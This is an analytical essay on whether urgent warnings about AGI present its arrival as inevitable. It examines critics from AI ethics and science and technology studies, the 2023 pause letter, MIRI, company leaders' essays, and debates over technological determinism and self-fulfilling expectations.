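# Does warning of imminent AGI treat its arrival as destiny? The critics' charge and the replies

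## What the charge says and what "inevitable" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. The largest AI companies are trying to build it, and a loose group of researchers and campaigners has long warned that success could end in catastrophe. Their best-known statement is a warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in late May 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded with proposals for the global governance of AI, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

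Critics charge that urgent warnings about AGI present it as something that will happen to society, when in fact companies and governments are choosing to build it. They argue that a public that hears of AGI as an approaching event will debate how to prepare for it and forget to ask whether anyone should be building it. This charge does not depend on whether the danger is real.

The critics include AI ethics scholars, who made the charge in a 2023 dispute over an open letter calling for a pause. Others work in science and technology studies, which examines how societies produce and use technology, and a more recent group of writers regards AI as a "normal technology". Their main targets are risk researchers, meaning people and organisations whose work centres on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, though many critics also accuse company leaders. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg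 and Papyshev, 2025) says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark "argue that AGI is an unavoidable milestone". Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the charge but described it more sympathetically to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said the critics think that talking about AGI "as if inherently it's coming" deprives citizens of the agency to reimagine what it could be.

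### The terms

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI and traces the disagreement to conflicting values, because people who value different things in intelligence will define AGI differently. Fisher and Severini, who are political scientists, define it as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and acknowledge that this is not very precise. It is probably precise enough for an argument over whether anyone should build AGI.

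Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain, which is a stronger notion than AGI. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, with AGI as a stage on the way. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

To naturalize something is to present the result of human decisions as if it were a natural or necessary event. "The motorway will reach the valley" has the same grammar as "the glacier will reach the valley", but a ministry decides whether to build the motorway. *Momentum*, an essay on technology studies, describes the older view that technology, like fate, was "a product of human action beyond human control". The critics complain that talk of AGI's arrival brings this view back.

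### Strong and soft determinism

Scholars call the older view technological determinism. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes it as the widely held belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technological development follows its own internal logic and determines social change.

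That definition joins two claims, one about where technology comes from and one about what it does to people. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took them separately. On the origin of technology, he came close to the strong form. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence was that different inventors often reach the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that experts can forecast its general direction decades ahead. He thought the order should be fixed because a society can build only what it has the knowledge and tools for. Watt and Boulton, for example, struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because the metal-working of their day was inadequate.

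Heilbroner was more careful about the effects of technology. Some engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but he cited the reply that Japan had women office workers even though typewriters had played almost no part in it. He recommended what William James had called "soft determinism", under which machines strongly influence social life without determining it.

Much of this is compatible with the critics' position. Heilbroner claimed a fixed sequence only for societies interested in developing such technology, and he called technological progress itself a social activity. Even if the steam-mill must come after the hand-mill, it does not follow that anyone has to build one.

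In the AI debate the soft form usually appears as the idea of technological momentum: a system gathers inertia once people have built it, but people can still redirect it. Dafoe's example is the American city. Once planners had spread cities out for the car, a dense centre for pedestrians became hard to recover, because so much money had already gone into roads and suburbs. Hard is not impossible, though the cost of changing course rises with delay, and so a believer in momentum has a reason to object early. (Dafoe himself suspects that people overstate how far early choices lock a technology in.)

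Historians of technology have largely given up the strong form of technological determinism. Hughes points to Louis Hunter's 1949 study of American steamboats, which showed that boats on the Mississippi differed in technical detail from those on eastern rivers because the rivers differed. Hughes thought the study made it hard to maintain that there is a single best way to do technology regardless of place. Later sociologists went further and recorded the dead ends and rival visions behind the bicycle and the aeroplane. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, his department regarded determinism as a straw man, a view no serious scholar held. Since almost nobody accepts the label, calling a risk researcher a determinist proves little until the critic says which claim about AGI's arrival the researcher has made.

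### Five statements about arrival

There are at least five such claims, and debaters often run them together.

1. *Someone can build AGI.* Fisher and Severini report Bostrom's view, from 2009, that superintelligence is probably feasible, though nobody can guarantee this in advance.
2. *Someone will probably build it soon.* In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, and perhaps considerably sooner.
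3. *Someone will build it unless others act.* The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with existential risk, describes a race towards superintelligence and asks governments to create an international "off switch".
4. *Nobody can stop it.* Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that technological progress would soon produce a future as "unimaginably great" as it is "unstoppable".
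5. *Society's only task is to adapt.* Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, describes promoters of AI who admonish teachers that students must learn to use it or become uncompetitive. They are talking about today's tools, but people say the same of AGI.

Engineers may be able to run the motorway through the old town, but the council still has to decide whether to approve it. Someone can forecast that the council will probably approve it next spring, and councillors can read the forecast and vote the other way. Residents who warn that the road will go through unless people turn up at the hearing are trying to bring people there. All of these people can consistently treat the road as a political decision. A neighbour who announces that nobody can stop the road is advising everyone to stay at home, and one who adds that the only thing left is to buy thicker windows has moved on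 to adapting to it.

A speaker can make a forecast so confidently that listeners take it for a certainty, and may count on them doing so. But "probably" makes a forecast uncertain and "unless" makes it conditional, so a critic who drops these words is answering a different claim.

"Nobody can stop it" does not require the strong form of determinism. Dafoe accepts the historians' point that technology merely opens a door, but replies that military and economic competition forces people through. In his view, people decide every step under pressure from rivals, so showing that their interests and ideas played a part does not refute him. His view also does not imply that people can "only adapt". According to the summary of the interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, broad patterns may be inevitable while people keep some ability to steer how a technology develops, who develops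 it and what they use it for first. Politics therefore still matters, but if the broad patterns include AGI, people cannot choose whether it gets built.

Someone who thinks people can "only adapt" to AI can still favour large political changes, so long as none of them touches the decision to build it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for treating AI as an outside force acting on Americans. Sanders's remedies include a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. These are large political choices, but they all concern life after AI has arrived.

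Eisikovits cites smartphones as a case where a society changed course. They had come to seem a fact of life, but school districts across the United States began to ban them after evidence emerged of harm to teenagers. The example is evidence against "only adapt", but weaker evidence against "nobody can stop it", because the schools restricted the use of an existing product and did not prevent anyone from making it.

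Oldenburg and Papyshev show how easily the statements are confused. They compared three manifestos by asking, among other things, whether each presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves space for human agency. They call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic", yet report that it acknowledges a narrow window for intervention through international policy. By their own account, MIRI considers catastrophe virtually certain *without* radical action, which is an "unless" statement. They also find determinism in the investor Marc Andreessen's case for unrestrained technology and in the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group critical of the industry. Their reason in DAIR's case is that it expects AI to entrench inequality unless people resist. If a warning that includes a way to avoid the harm counts as determinism, nearly every warning does. A better complaint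 would be that MIRI offers only one way out and treats every other policy as leading to catastrophe. That position can fairly be called narrow, but it still leaves people a choice.

### Doubting AGI and claiming a choice

The critics make two distinct claims. The *scepticism claim* is that AGI is not near, or is not a coherent goal. The *choice claim* is that whether to build AGI is a political decision, however feasible it may be. Neither claim follows from the other, but many critics hold both. *Unsocial Intelligence*, for instance, reports that AGI has no agreed definition and also warns that current approaches risk mistaking political questions about AGI for technical ones.

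Theodore Modis, a forecaster whom Fisher and Severini discuss at length, is a sceptic who does not make the choice claim. He rejects the prediction of runaway progress because he thinks growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off. He treats these curves as natural patterns, much like the growth of an animal population. One of his curves had internet use levelling off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent. His reasons for doubting that superintelligence is coming leave about as little room for human decisions as the predictions he rejects. The philosopher John Searle also argued against AGI without addressing who should decide, because he held that real intelligence depends on biology.

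The choice claim does not depend on scepticism. DAIR, in Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even where those systems are technically feasible. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) objects that stories of salvation and apocalypse make AGI seem "urgent and unavoidable, regardless of its technical feasibility", and this objection would still hold if AGI proved feasible. Awkwardly for the critics, MIRI also holds the choice claim without scepticism, since it believes that superintelligence is approaching fast and that governments can and should stop it.

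Different evidence would also count against each claim. Rapid technical progress would weaken the scepticism claim but not the choice claim. It might even make the choice claim more pressing, since people need to decide whether to build AGI only if it can be built. Evidence that no government or group of governments could restrain the builders would damage the choice claim.

### Whose statements?

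*Unsocial Intelligence* cautions that AGI sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. *Deep Hype*, for example, lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Bostrom, Hinton and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as people who warn of AGI as an existential risk. Kurzweil is better known for welcoming the Singularity, the point at which he expects human and machine intelligence to merge, and he has called it our "destiny". Such claims go back at least to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1983, and not everyone who now worries about AGI shares them.

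Company leaders come closest to claiming "nobody can stop it". Besides Altman, Fisher and Severini cite Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose book *The Coming Wave* (2023) treats exponential progress as beyond doubt. Eisikovits points out that such people earn their living from AI's adoption and so gain when others think it inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes a subtler approach in two essays on AGI, one of them by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both essays concede risks but include them in an optimistic story, and both place the firm at the centre of the future while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors. The paper calls this "naturalizing the firms' authority". Amodei also gives public warnings, and has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. This may be one reason critics find it hard to distinguish the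 people building AI from the people alarmed by it.

Campaigners for a halt have the opposite interest. If MIRI persuaded its readers that nobody could stop superintelligence, it would have no reason to ask governments for an off switch.

Academic risk researchers mostly deal in probabilities, and the critics disagree about how to read them. Oldenburg and Papyshev say Bostrom calls AGI unavoidable, while Fisher and Severini class him as a "weak" believer, someone who thinks a transformation is likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini's reading seems sounder because they set out the conditions he attached. They do suspect that the expert surveys introduced a belief in inevitability into his estimate. About 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and people who answer questions about AGI's date tend to take AGI seriously already. If Fisher and Severini are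 right, Bostrom's date deserves less trust, which supports the scepticism claim but does not show that he denied that people have a choice.

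## AI ethics scholars: AGI as a set of corporate decisions

### A call for a pause and its answer

AI ethics scholars made the charge most concisely in a reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May there were over 27,000.

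Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. The letter's first footnote cites their 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence of risk. In a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the race towards larger AI experiments is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast ...". They called it a set of decisions that companies make for profit, and they objected to being told to "adapt" to a future that a few privileged people had settled in advance.

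The criticism of the word "adapt" is mostly unfair to the letter. The word occurs once, near the end, where the institute proposes that society enjoy the benefits of existing AI systems and get a chance to adapt to them while nobody trains anything stronger. Adapting to GPT-4 during a pause is quite different from adapting to AGI on the assumption that nobody can prevent it. The four scholars join the word to a phrase from another paragraph, in which the institute asks for institutions to cope with the disruption "that AI will cause". The complaint fits that phrase better, because it predicts disruption without any condition.

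The letter also shows little sign of treating speed as the only choice. The institute questions whether to build at all, asking, "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The letter adds that such decisions do not belong to "unelected tech leaders", and that labs should develop powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Labs may never meet that condition. The institute says society has already paused other technologies, including human cloning.

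The remedy is more timid than the question, though, and here the four scholars have a point. The six-month pause is only a delay, which the labs were to spend writing shared safety protocols that they would need only if they meant to start again. The Future of Life Institute also gave the job of writing those protocols to the labs, together with independent experts, only a few paragraphs after saying that tech leaders should not decide. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the scholars' statement, says that rapid AI progress "is forcing our societies to adapt with incredible speed". Although the document defends a pause, that sentence attributes the forcing to progress and leaves out the companies, which is the habit of speech that the critics complain about.

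The statement overstates its case again when it says the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms from AI. The statement lists the spread of synthetic media among those harms, but the letter's first question is whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and the letter recommends liability for harm that AI causes. The scholars could have accurately said that the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or companies taking people's data.

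There is also an awkward difference in what the two sides asked for. The scholars wanted regulation that would make companies document their training data, disclose when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. At a live Truthdig event later that year, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, an audience member asked what policies to support if a pause was the wrong one, and Gebru spoke of exploited workers, synthetic text polluting the information supply, and harmful uses of AI at borders and in policing. Policies on these matters may well be better than a six-month pause, and they would last longer. But unlike the letter's signatories, the scholars did not ask anyone to stop training larger models.

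### The argument in four premises

The statement contains an argument that can survive an uncharitable reading of the letter. It has four premises:

1. Companies choose to build ever larger AI systems, and they do so for profit.
2. Talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the systems look like the agents, when the agents are the people who build them.
3. Once that happens, the public stops holding the builders to account.
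4. People whom AI already harms lose their say, because the debate has moved on to imagined machines and the experts on them.

The argument does not need the claim about profit. A company that builds AGI for glory, or out of a sincere wish to save the world, is still choosing to build it. The claim about choice is sound as far as it goes. The institute thought that the labs might themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and a decision under pressure remains a decision. (Whether one company's refusal would change anything is a different matter, and Dafoe's argument about competition bears on that.)

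The argument that describing AI systems as digital minds leads to lost accountability is weaker, because people can fear a machine and still be angry at its manufacturer. Neighbours who call a dog dangerous usually want the council to make its owner buy a muzzle. The institute described AI systems as minds that nobody can reliably control, and in the same letter it asked for liability and for outside audits of the labs.

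The step is more convincing when the company building the AI is the one describing it, because a company that calls its product a new kind of mind can seem to be observing events rather than causing them. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make this argument in a later paper. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, companies that present AI as humanlike can avoid answering for the exploitative practices behind it, and those that call their work "safety" can do the same while concentrating power. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres gives the example of an OpenAI contractor that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through violent and abusive text. The case shows that harm went on while company leaders talked about benefiting humanity, but not that the talk let them get away with it, since companies in many industries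 treat contractors badly without mentioning digital minds.

The claim about who gets a say has better support. The scholars name the people they have in mind, including immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. The letter's prominent signatories are mostly professors, founders and directors. The letter objects to the power of unelected tech leaders, but several tech leaders signed it, which raises the question of whether the other signatories have any public mandate.

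### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, explains in more detail how accountability might weaken. In a chapter on AGI, it calls the idea "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other one. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the climate impact of data centres. He argued that humans are not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AGI offers a better chance. Promoters of AGI can leave the AGI to work out a solution, whereas promoters of earlier technical fixes had to explain how their product would solve the problem.

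The institute thinks that this talk gives AI "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company does not achieve AGI, another will, which gives governments an excuse not to act. It also observes that under both Biden and Trump, the United States government used investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate to push American firms ahead. This is strong evidence that AGI is a matter of choice, because a government that funds a technology is poorly placed to describe it as beyond human control. Similarly, in the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative that promised broad advances in AI. Fear of Japan helped win support for the initiative, which failed to meet its own goals.

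AI Now also worries about whose knowledge counts. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say in the use of facial recognition in classrooms. Stories about AGI make this harder because in them, workers appear as passive recipients of a great transformation, even though they know the most about their jobs. The institute also cites an example from chemistry, in which researchers announced in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed to systematic errors that the automated process had missed.

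The chapter is less careful about risk researchers. It asserts that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, by making flawed systems look all-powerful and by feeding the idea of an arms race with China. The footnote to the first part of that claim cites an article about why Hinton had become frightened of the technology. This is evidence of his fear, but not that it sped up development, which would require examples of investors or officials who acted on it.

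In the *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability". When tech leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that the usual forecast for AGI, five to twenty years away, is near enough to justify huge investment today and far enough away to put off any reckoning. He notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. He also argues that people who treat "alignment", or getting AI systems to do what humans want, as the central problem are assuming that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

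O'Sullivan says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. This is true of Altman and Musk but not of the people campaigning for a halt. His account of the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI also complicates his thesis. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour, the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with the interests of capital. If such talk can conflict with those interests, it cannot be only a tool for making money.

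His proposals are closer to the pause letter than his tone suggests. He would consider both a requirement that developers show a system is safe before deploying it and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. He also proposes measures the letter lacks, including citizens' assemblies with real authority and public ownership of some computing power. These address the complaint about who gets a say without requiring anyone to deny that the danger is real.

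### A constraint or an outcome

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the charge most clearly in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They argue that the speculation that AGI may exist one day becomes an assumption, which then constrains every other policy choice. They would rather treat AGI as one possible outcome of policy, which people can promote or avoid like any other.

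The charge of naturalizing AGI therefore applies to a speaker who takes its arrival as fixed and arranges everything else around it, but not to one who treats its arrival as something to permit or forbid, however frightening the forecast.

Some of the paper's targets do badly on the test. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have written about how to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. In the passages that Loi and his co-authors quote, they discuss which problems people must start on before superintelligence can help with them, but not whether to have the explosion. Much work on alignment is similarly about how to make superintelligence safe, on the assumption that it is coming. A researcher may work on alignment as insurance, without thinking AGI certain, but then somebody else has to ask whether to build AGI.

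In a footnote, the paper classes Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, whose title includes "We Need to Shut it All Down", as pessimistic determinism. This is a mistake under the paper's own test. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut AI development down, so he is treating AGI as an outcome to avoid, which is what the paper says the debate neglects. Oldenburg and Papyshev made the same mistake about MIRI. The pause letter also passes the test, apart from its remark about what AI "will cause".

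### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres reply that the people who want to build AGI and the people who want to stop it belong to one movement. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many members of these overlapping schools of thought hope that technology will carry humanity far beyond its present limits. Gebru and Torres trace the schools, through transhumanism, to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Torres, a former longtermist, said at the Truthdig event that the accelerationists and the "doomers" imagine the same future of digital people and space colonies, but differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

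Gebru's evidence is a history of AI companies. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI. When Google bought it, Musk and others grew alarmed and founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in the same circles. Musk then signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company. This history supports the idea that fear of AGI has sped up its development much better than AI Now's evidence does, because at each step somebody cited the danger as a reason to build. It is also slightly in tension with the claim that companies build for profit. Gebru reconciles the two by calling the movement a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it asks them to save the future while letting them keep their money.

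But an idea's origin does not determine what people now do with it. Torres writes in Truthdig that TESCREAL drives the race to build AGI and also inspires people who insist on stopping AGI at all costs. And not everyone who warns about AGI comes from the movement. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio, the first signatory of the pause letter, did not belong to it. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

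The shared roots explain why many who warn about AGI still want it in the end. The pause letter expresses hope for "a flourishing future with AI", and Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that humanity could lose most of its people in preventing AGI and still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday". People with such hopes may see the decision as one about when and under what conditions to build AGI. That discussion leaves little room for people who do not want AGI on any terms, and the line about "how fast to run" will seem fair to them.

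### Refusing a myth

Many of these scholars also say that AGI is a myth. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague term that refers to no imminent technology. AI Now cites scholars who think large models can never be intelligent in the way that even bumblebees are, and a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Torres finds no plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone. Yet these writers also want society to reject the pursuit of AGI, which may seem odd if they think it does not exist.

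A critic can usually deny that AGI will arrive and still consistently oppose the attempt to build it. A king's treasurer can say that lead will never turn into gold, and also that the court should stop paying for the alchemist's furnace because it is using up the forest and poisoning the apprentices. Hanna and Bender argue in this way when they say that promises of AGI help to justify the Stargate data-centre programme, and helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed. Those decisions do harm whether or not AGI arrives.

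Gebru and Torres raise a similar objection from engineering. Engineers test a system against its intended use, but nobody can write adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has said what it should and should not be used for. They therefore consider the attempt to build one unsafe whether or not it succeeds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, who helped write the 2023 statement, also object to AGI as a goal for the field. They argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI has brought controversy where a shared goal should bring agreement. Their objection does not require AGI to be impossible.

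The two claims conflict if "myth" means that nobody could ever build AGI and "refusal" means refusing AGI itself. Nobody needs to ban something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. AI Now warns that AGI, if anyone achieved it, would concentrate power still further in a few companies. That is a good reason to refuse AGI, but someone who is sure it cannot happen can't consistently give it.

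Calling AGI a myth does not by itself lead to refusal. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) also calls all-powerful AGI a myth, but concludes that fear of it can lead to overregulation and stifle innovation. Hanna and Bender start from a similar premise and reach nearly the opposite policy. The case for refusal therefore depends on beliefs the two sides don't share, about the companies and the harm they are doing now.

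Teaching people to oppose AGI because it cannot work also carries a practical risk, since they will lose their reason to oppose it if it appears to work. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) was already a response to a commentary in *Nature* declaring that AGI had arrived. Salvaggio may be right that it has not, but a critic whose case depends on AGI being a myth has to win that argument again with each new model.

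A critic can argue without contradiction that AGI is not coming and that, if it could come, the decision would still belong to the public. O'Sullivan takes roughly this position. He doubts the forecasts, but says that his proposals do not depend on whether AGI arrives. The 2023 statement is more open to objection because it ends by telling readers to turn their attention from "imaginary" digital minds to the exploitative practices of the companies that claim to be building them. That is good advice if the minds are imaginary, but if they are not, readers who follow it will not be asking whether anyone should build them.

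## Science and technology studies: how talk of a future helps to produce it

AI ethics scholars accuse companies of presenting a decision as a forecast. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) add that the forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If they are right, people who announce that AGI is coming are also helping to build it, whether or not they mean to.

### From a promise to a commitment

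The idea comes from the sociology of expectations, a branch of STS that studies how claims about future technologies affect what people do now. Emilio Barkett summarises it in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, drawing on work by Harro van Lente and by Mads Borup and colleagues. On this account, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

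Suppose a developer tells a mountain village that a ski resort is coming. Villagers who believe him borrow money to build hotels, and some of their children train as instructors. The undecided lift company now finds beds and staff waiting, so the resort is more likely than it was before the announcement. The hotel owners have loans to repay, so they defend the resort whenever somebody questions it. After a few years the villagers no longer mention an old plan for a cheese dairy, though they never voted against it.

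AGI has attracted money on a larger scale. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces cites Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The 2025 round was the largest that a private technology start-up had ever raised, and its declared purpose was to fund AGI research, though researchers still disagreed about what AGI was. The investors were backing an expectation, and their money presumably made AGI more likely.

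Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they wanted different things from it. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such strategies create a "lock-in", because investments must produce returns and promises must be kept.

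An option can become locked in without being the best one. Petr Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an Act of Parliament in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the adoption of a single standard in place of more than twenty incompatible gauges. Later engineers in both countries had to work with standards that politics and war had done much to decide.

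Barkett calls the last step foreclosure. Futures in which other institutions develop AGI, or develop it more slowly or under different rules, "are not argued against; they simply do not appear". The critics' charge depends most on this step, but there is little evidence for it. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a study that suggests otherwise, in which Onur Bakiner read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found conflicting views of what AI is and how far the law should steer it. The respondents clearly still saw alternatives. But they were a self-selected group responding to a law about AI in general, so the study cannot show whether the option of not building AGI has dropped out of discussion.

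The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that brings about its own truth a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, which Jedlička retells, a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Belief is enough to cause a bank run, because a run consists entirely of what people do, but AGI also depends on whether anyone can get it to work. If AGI is feasible, high expectations can make it arrive sooner. If it is not, they can lead people to waste a great deal of money. In both cases people are making choices, which is all the choice claim requires.

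### Visions with an institution behind them

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study sociotechnical imaginaries, which are larger than a single promise. Their definition begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". People who share such a vision believe that science and technology can bring it about, and the vision includes a view of how people ought to live. A private daydream or an anonymous blogger's prediction does not qualify, because an institution must back an imaginary and perform it in public.

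Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by comparing states, including South Korea, where the government built a vision of national development around nuclear energy. Barkett argues that AI companies now do for AGI what governments once did for nuclear power. He worries that the companies are less accountable to the public. Voters can remove a government whose vision they dislike, but OpenAI and Anthropic have obligations to their investors and no formal duty to the public whose future they describe.

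The concept of an imaginary fits warnings less well, because an imaginary is by definition a vision of a *desirable* future, and MIRI warns of extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev still write of imaginaries of risk, which can make sense because MIRI also has a vision of a future it wants, in which humanity survives. It is harder to say which institutions have stabilized that vision, since the leading companies are doing what MIRI asks them to stop. The best candidate Oldenburg and Papyshev offer is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They say that it accepts ever more powerful models as inevitable, but also that it takes a pluralistic approach that includes current harms, so it has hardly adopted MIRI's vision.

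### From Henry Adams to Mustafa Suleyman

People were predicting runaway technological progress long before AI companies existed. Fisher and Severini trace this history by reading the most prominent forecasters and sorting them by how certain they claimed to be.

They begin in 1904 with the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from this. He later extended the law to thought itself, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1983, Vinge published the first claim that this singularity was inevitable. He was less sure how it would come, and said that the technical process was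 "not important".

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge gave three reasons for expecting superintelligent machines: technological progress would keep accelerating, machines would improve themselves in an intelligence explosion, and people would compete. He argued that there was so much to gain from such machines that people would do anything to be the first to build them.

The argument from competition was new, and it differs in kind from the other two. Adams's law was supposed to hold whatever anyone wanted, but Vinge was predicting how people would behave. Such a prediction can help make itself true, because anyone who believes that rivals will press ahead regardless has a reason to do the same. It is also easier to prevent the predicted outcome, since people can change their rivals' incentives or make agreements with them.

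Kurzweil went back to something more like a law of nature. When critics objected that every technology eventually levels off, he replied that a new one takes over each time, so that a series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth. He extended this pattern back to the Big Bang. Suleyman, writing in 2023, used both kinds of explanation. As Fisher and Severini read him, he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology and elsewhere attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of company leaders. He never quite settles which explanation is right, and the difference matters in practice because a government can tax or regulate an incentive but not a property of technology itself.

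Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Two developers who each expect the other to build AGI both have a reason to hurry. This is the clearest statement of the self-fulfilling mechanism in STS-style work on AGI, but it rests on reasoning about incentives. Fisher and Severini do not document a company or government that sped up because it believed AGI was inevitable.

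Their history also complicates any simple version of the mechanism, because confident talk was evidently not enough to attract investment. Nobody seems to have invested in Adams's prophecy, and Vinge had declared the singularity inevitable some forty years before OpenAI raised its $40 billion. Belsunces suggests that investors also needed results. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on "scaling laws", which suggested that larger models perform better, and the success of ChatGPT then made the claim look right. By that point investors had both a story and some results, and it's difficult to say how much of the money each attracted.

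### Two essays by company leaders

Barkett compares how the heads of two AI companies describe the future of AI. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, is about a thousand words long. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared the following month and is ten times as long. The companies have a reason to sound different because they are rivals, and they also have different attitudes to risk. Barkett therefore infers that the similarities between the essays come at least partly from the position both companies occupy, and not just from the two men's personalities.

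Barkett finds four moves that both authors make. Two were described above: they make their concessions about risk part of an optimistic story, and they make their companies seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses. In a third, which Barkett calls the "self-exemption move", the author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei, for example, writes that he is put off by leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, but goes on to imagine the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

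The remaining move, "teleological naturalization", is the most relevant to the charge. It presents AGI as the next stage of a history that was always heading there. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next. He also reduces decades of disputed research and enormous investment to "deep learning worked". Barkett reasonably objects that this makes the outcome of many decisions sound like a fact of nature.

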